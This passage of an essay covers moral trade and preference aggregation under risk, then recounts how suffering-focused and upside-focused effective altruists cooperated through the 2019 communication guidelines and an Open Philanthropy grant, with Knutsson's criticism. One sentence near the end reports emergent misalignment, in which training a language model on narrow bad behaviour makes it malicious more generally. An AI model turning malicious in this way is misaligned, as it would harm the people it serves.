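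Some people also reject the requirement that the group use expected utility. Under expected utility, a group that is indifferent between a and b must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin flip between the two, yet the coin flip seems fairer. The Nash solution can favour the coin flip, as it did for Dora and Umar, but doing so violates one of the axioms of expected utility theory.

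As MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord note, the philosopher John Broome showed that if members of a group have coherent preferences but disagree about probabilities, the group's preferences can't be coherent and also respect every unanimous preference. But perhaps a group shouldn't respect all of them. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning, though they can't both be right. A group might therefore defer to unanimous preferences only when its members also agree on the relevant probabilities.

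### When the parties treat risk itself differently

The theorem also fails if a member doesn't follow expected utility theory. Suppose Dora now follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², so she values a fair coin flip at its worse outcome plus a quarter of the difference between the two outcomes. Umar gets the same amount whatever happens, so the fund should be indifferent whenever Dora is. Let the fund rank gambles by expected utility, with a utility of 0 when Dora gets 0 units and 1 when she gets 100.

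| Coin flip for Dora | Sure amount she finds equally good | Fund's utility for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 25 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 25 or 100 | 43.75 | 0.75 |
| 6.25 or 43.75 | 15.625 | 0.5 |

The first and last rows together imply that the fund is indifferent between giving Dora 25 units and giving her 15.625. But she prefers 25 and Umar is indifferent, so the fund fails to respect a preference that nobody opposes. It could avoid the contradiction only by giving her no weight. If the fund used Dora's rule instead, the same problem would arise with gambles that affect only Umar, who follows expected utility theory.

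The problem remains even if both parties are cautious in the same way. Suppose a coin flip gives each of them either 0 or 100 units. In one version they win or lose together, and in the other exactly one of them wins. Each values their own gamble at 25 in both versions, so the fund should be indifferent between the versions. But if the fund adds up the units and applies the parties' cautious rule to the total, it values the first version, an even chance of 0 or 200, at only 50, and the second, a certain 100, at 100.

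In *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, Thibault Gajdos, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud (2008) proved that a group can respect its members' unanimous preferences only if it is neutral towards uncertainty. Cautious members who each consider a range of probabilities can't form such a group, even if they all consider the same range. The result covers a broad class of preferences over events whose probabilities may be unknown, including expected utility and many rules that depart from it. Stéphane Zuber (2016) similarly found, for another wide class of preferences, that aggregation is impossible unless everyone, including the group, maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

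These results rule out a single ranking that covers every gamble and always respects unanimity, but particular deals are still possible. For example, a cautious Dora and a risk-neutral Umar could still both gain by settling a contest instead of gambling on it. The results don't affect parties whose caution comes from a concave utility function, since those parties still follow expected utility theory.

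If Dora and Umar want a standing rule anyway, they could agree on one attitude to risk for the fund and respect unanimity only when the outcomes are certain. Suppose they make the fund risk-neutral, so the rule is to take the option with the highest average total of their units. The first option gives Dora an even chance of 0 or 100 and Umar a sure 10. The second gives Dora a sure 30 and Umar a sure 15. Dora values her gamble as much as a sure 25, so both of them prefer the second option. But the rule selects the first, because its average total is 60 and the second option's total is 45.

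## How altruists with different weightings have cooperated

Dora and Umar have real counterparts in effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. Some members put preventing suffering first, while many others care most about a large and flourishing future. The two groups share funders, conferences and research topics, and in 2019 they wrote guidelines for discussing each other's concerns.

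### How people weigh happiness against suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments in which 5,776 members of the public judged imaginary populations. On average, participants gave suffering more weight than happiness.

How much more heavily people weighted suffering than happiness depended on the question. In a pilot study, 172 people imagined a button that would create a world containing 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median number of happy people they required before they would push it was 1,000, or 100 for each person who suffers. The asymmetry was weaker in a study of 474 people. Perhaps participants in the pilot pictured mild happiness and severe suffering, or didn't like the idea of creating a world at all.

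Another question was what percentage of people would have to be happy for a world to be positive overall. If happiness and suffering are equally intense, an answer of 60 percent implies an exchange rate of k = 1.5. But someone with k = 1 might also say 60 percent if she wants a clear surplus before calling a world positive. She might then also want 60 percent to be unhappy before calling a world negative. Asking both versions of the question would show whether this explains some of the asymmetry.

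The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found as generally weak, but argues that the public's views, on average, still imply a priority on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. But by the test given at the start, k = 1.5 favours prevention only if the effort needed to prevent one unit of bad would otherwise create less than 1.5 units of good. Gloor's threshold for the long-term future was far higher.

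These answers also came from the general public, so they don't show how many effective altruists hold either view. The organised suffering-focused group was certainly small. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which called itself the main group advocating for reducing suffering within the movement, planned a 2020 budget of $994,000 and the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff.

### Reasons to cooperate

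Suppose a suffering-focused group and an upside-focused group each choose between two projects. A group's own project is worth 10 units to it and nothing to the other group, while a shared project is worth 7 units to each. (The numbers are invented.) If both work on their own projects, each gets 10. If both work on shared ones, each gets 14. But a group gets 17 if it works on its own project while the other works on a shared one, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

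Repeated dealings can solve this problem. If both groups follow the grim strategy described earlier, cooperating is in a group's interest when it gives the next round at least 43 percent of the weight it gives the current one.

Suffering-focused writers give several other reasons to cooperate. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, argues that an unfriendly movement puts off people who might have joined it, partly because they care how membership makes them look. A friendly movement can also draw on aims that most people share to some extent. Most people would agree to prevent intense suffering if they had to give up almost nothing, and their weak support could add up to a great deal.

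Vinding's other argument applies specifically to agents who fear the worst outcomes. He thinks that polarisation, hatred and retribution may be among the main causes of *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Needlessly provoking people could therefore contribute to the outcomes that suffering reducers want to prevent. It could also make their values a target for revenge, and few others care enough about those values to protect them.

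Vinding acknowledges that cooperation may be a mistake when others are aggressive, or when it has become too accommodating. He thinks people may be biased against cooperation because they want to show loyalty to their own side, but that fear of confrontation can also make them cooperate too much.

Moral uncertainty gives people a reason to help other value systems even if they expect nothing in return. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor advises readers who are unsure of their values to look for projects that do a lot of good on both downside-focused and upside-focused views. He imagines a future that is excellent except for a problem that makes part of the population suffer. Nearly every value system would favour a targeted solution to that problem, but only a few would favour preventing the whole future, including its happiness.

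The earlier figures for a flawed paradise, with 9.9 units of good and 0.1 of bad, show how much these solutions differ. Removing only the suffering raises the future's value from 9.8 to 9.9 for an agent with k = 1, and from −90.1 to 9.9 for one with k = 1,000. Preventing the future altogether gives both agents 0, which is a loss of 9.8 units for the first but about 90 percent of the possible improvement for the second.

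### Cooperating with distant strangers

Another argument for cooperation requires no contact between the parties. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* describes *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which Caspar Oesterheld wrote about in 2017. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do but have different values. Although we can't influence them, our deciding to do what is good by their values is evidence that they will decide to do what is good by ours.

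Suppose the second group in the two-project example is too far away to contact. The suffering-focused group gives up 3 units by choosing the shared project, and gains 7 if the distant group does the same. It should choose the shared project if doing so makes it at least 43 percentage points more confident that the distant group does too. That requires the two groups to reason very similarly. With 1,000 such groups, an increase of 0.043 percentage points for each would be enough.

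Many philosophers would reject this reasoning because they think a decision should depend only on what it causes. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Oesterheld and three others, argues that altruists should follow it even if they think it is significantly less likely to be correct than the causal view, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's review of 2019. If the reasoning is correct, many similar decisions elsewhere multiply the importance of each choice. This argument won't persuade anyone who distrusts multiplying large stakes by small probabilities.

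It is also unclear what evidential cooperation would require. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that we might have to maximise a weighted sum of the values of agents across the universe. We would then face Dora and Umar's problem of choosing the weights, but without being able to ask most of the agents what they want. If few of those agents are downside-focused, the sum could give suffering much less weight than the Center's supporters do.

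### If one side became much stronger

Several of these reasons depend on the suffering-focused group being weak. If it could get what it wanted without partners, it would need recruits, donors and a good reputation much less, and others could do little to punish it for breaking its word. The same is true of the upside-focused group, which is already larger.

Like the replies to the world-destruction objection, some of the practical arguments against violence depend on the potential attackers having little power. EAF's guidelines warn that any attempt to cause human extinction would very probably fail or backfire, but a far more powerful group might not believe this.

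Moral uncertainty should remain a reason to cooperate after a change in power, because winning doesn't show that the winner's values are right. But it offers no protection against someone who has no doubts. A rule against violence would also remain in force if people valued it for its own sake, and EAF's guidelines appeal to rights and common-sense morality as well as to consequences. Evidential cooperation doesn't depend on the local balance of power either, because the choices of a group that controlled everything within reach would still be evidence about what dominant groups elsewhere do. Of the reasons that remain, this is the only one that offers the stronger side a gain by its own values, and it is also the most contested.

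### The 2019 guidelines

According to EAF, the two groups had collaborated little before 2018, even though their philosophical views overlapped and both worked on risks from AI. EAF responded to feedback from other effective altruists by doing less public advocacy for its moral views and more research on reducing s-risks. In 2019 it worked with Nick Beckstead on two communication guidelines. Beckstead was then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and had argued in his dissertation that the long-term future could be astronomically valuable.

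The guidelines are separate documents, each addressed to one side. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* for suffering-focused authors. They worried about readers who combine three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that they should maximise expected value whatever anyone else thinks, and that they should act on their ideas literally and creatively. Someone who holds all three is more likely to do something harmful. EAF already argued against the second belief, and the third is central to effective altruism, so Vollmer and colleagues asked authors to promote the first less.

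Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* for people who work on the long-term future from other perspectives. Its endorsers included Open Philanthropy, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

| Subject | Vollmer and colleagues ask suffering-focused authors to | Beckstead asks other authors to |
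|---|---|---|
| How good the future will be | Write about practical ways to reduce s-risks, without saying how bad the future could be overall | Acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives |
| Disagreements about values | Include some of the best arguments against their own position | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject |
| The other side's priorities | Consider mentioning that preventing extinction and ensuring a flourishing future also matter | Mention ways to prevent astronomical harm, if they are comfortable doing so and the audience is receptive |
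| Conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

Both documents recommend reading about moral trade, and both say in nearly the same words that violence in the name of doing good is unacceptable. In its document, EAF also asks authors to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context and suggests sharing risky material privately instead of publishing it.

The two sides made different concessions. Beckstead mostly asked his readers to mention risks and assumptions they might have left out. Vollmer and colleagues asked theirs to say more about opposing views than academic norms require, but also to leave some things unsaid. In return, they expected joint research retreats with leading AI researchers, advice from senior colleagues, and better access to donors and talented recruits.

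### The grant and the critic

EAF also received a grant in July 2019, when Open Philanthropy awarded it $1 million over two years, or about half of EAF's planned 2020 budget per year. Open Philanthropy wrote in its grant announcement, *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019), that it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's earlier work because speculative writing about suffering could be counterproductive if communicated carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to focus more on objectives that different value systems share. Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators.

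Knutsson (2019), whose reply to the world-destruction objection was discussed earlier, had been a researcher at EAF's research institute. He objected that the guidelines suppressed pessimistic views about ethics and the future. They covered scholarly publications as well as blogs, and he understood them to bind anyone EAF employed or funded. He also says EAF told him, in effect, that he could probably get future funding if he followed them. A manager asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world-destruction argument, which a journal had already accepted. He refused to change either, and asked EAF to remove him from the institute's website.

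Knutsson suspected that the grant was partly a payment for silence. He gathered from a conversation with a manager at EAF that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF hadn't written the guidelines. He asked both organisations whether this was true. By his account, Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to the grant page, and EAF's co-director declined to discuss the matter.

The grant page shows that Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage a more cooperative approach, and EAF linked the guidelines to increased interest from major funders, including this grant. This doesn't show that the grant was conditional on the guidelines. Knutsson's account is one person's version of private conversations, and he says he doesn't think anyone at EAF had malicious intentions.

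Knutsson's complaint raises a problem that the simple theory of moral trade leaves out. Even if EAF and Open Philanthropy both thought the arrangement made the world better, it still had downsides for writers like him, who had a pessimistic argument to make and hadn't agreed to it. EAF later admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the full guidelines sooner. It made both documents public at the end of 2019.

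### What happened to the guidelines

EAF planned to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which began as an EAF project, then planned to evaluate the guidelines' effects in 2021. After talking to Open Philanthropy, the Center extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022, but it had not been able to give the project as much time as it wanted. In its 2022 review, the Center said it was still communicating carefully about s-risks, which limited its outreach.

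The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) doesn't mention the guidelines. EAF stopped operating in 2025, according to the Center's *Transparency* page, which was updated in October 2026 and still lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among the Center's institutional funders. The relationship seems to have lasted, but this is little evidence of whether the guidelines changed what people wrote.

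In May 2019, EAF held a workshop near San Francisco on preventing bad outcomes from AI, with 21 researchers from institutions including DeepMind and OpenAI. On average, they rated it about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. MacAskill and Carl Shulman, who both endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, co-wrote *The Evidentialist's Wager* with others, and EAF listed the paper in its research review.

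EAF's main research topic was conflict between advanced AI systems, including threats against altruistic values. By 2025, the Center was drafting proposals for AI companies on using safe Pareto improvements, the commitments described earlier that leave every side at least as well off. It had also helped discover *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious more generally. The Center especially worries about malicious AI because of the suffering it might cause. OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on the discovery, and both have reasons to want well-behaved models whatever they think about suffering.

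### What other people think of such deals

Outside effective altruism, most participants in Pelc's survey experiments accepted the deals described earlier, in which political opponents redirect their donations to a neutral charity. People with stronger views on the issue were significantly less likely to accept them. The experiments involved about 4,300 Americans in all, and Pelc reports them in an early draft.

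Pelc's model predicted that people would find a deal more attractive if their opponent was more committed. But participants were no more willing to trade with such opponents, perhaps because they didn't want to deal with them at all. The most common worry was that the other side wouldn't keep its word, and the next most common was that the deal turned beliefs into something to buy and sell. Knutsson objected to the grant partly for the second reason.

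Pelc also tried to make moral trade seem normal by telling some participants that members of Congress trade votes. This made them significantly less willing to trade, possibly because they disapproved of what Congress does. So citing precedents may not help persuade people.

In Pelc's study, people who judged actions by their consequences were more open to moral trade than those who relied on moral rules. Atheists were more open than believers, and liberals more than conservatives. Effective altruists often reason about consequences, which may make them unusually willing partners. But the deals in the study concerned party politics and abortion, so the answers are only indirect evidence about people who disagree over how to weigh suffering against happiness.

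### Compromise or common interests?

The two groups may have cooperated without compromising much. In the two-project example, suppose the shared project were worth 11 units to the suffering-focused group instead of 7. The group would then choose it over its own project without any agreement, and an observer might mistake that choice for a concession.

Some of what EAF did fits that description. It moved from public advocacy to research, which it considered "more pressing anyway". Vollmer and colleagues thought many of their recommendations were worth following even if the other side did nothing in return, because they protected the group's reputation and helped it attract talent and money. They also wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering already expected the long-term future to be very positive. Those researchers gave up little by not arguing the opposite.

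Beckstead asked little of the other side too. He didn't want anyone to cite work they thought undeserving, support proposals they found unpromising, or treat ideas as more plausible than they believed them to be. This protected honesty, but it also meant authors had to accommodate suffering-focused concerns only where they already thought these had some merit.

Common interests can't fully explain why cooperation increased, though. By EAF's account, the two groups already had overlapping views and both worked on AI risk when they were barely collaborating. Greater trust is another plausible cause. Vollmer and colleagues expected the guidelines to build trust, but the guidelines, the workshops and the grant all came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

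The record also contains no test of the hardest disagreements, such as whether reducing the risk of extinction is worthwhile if it makes space settlement more likely. The upside-focused side has not had to delay anything it badly wanted, and the suffering-focused side has never had a veto to give up. EAF depended on its partners for money, colleagues and influence, so it had good reason to accommodate them whatever it thought of compromise. Cooperation would face a harder test if the suffering-focused side could block a project its partners considered enormously valuable, and had to choose between blocking it and accepting safeguards.
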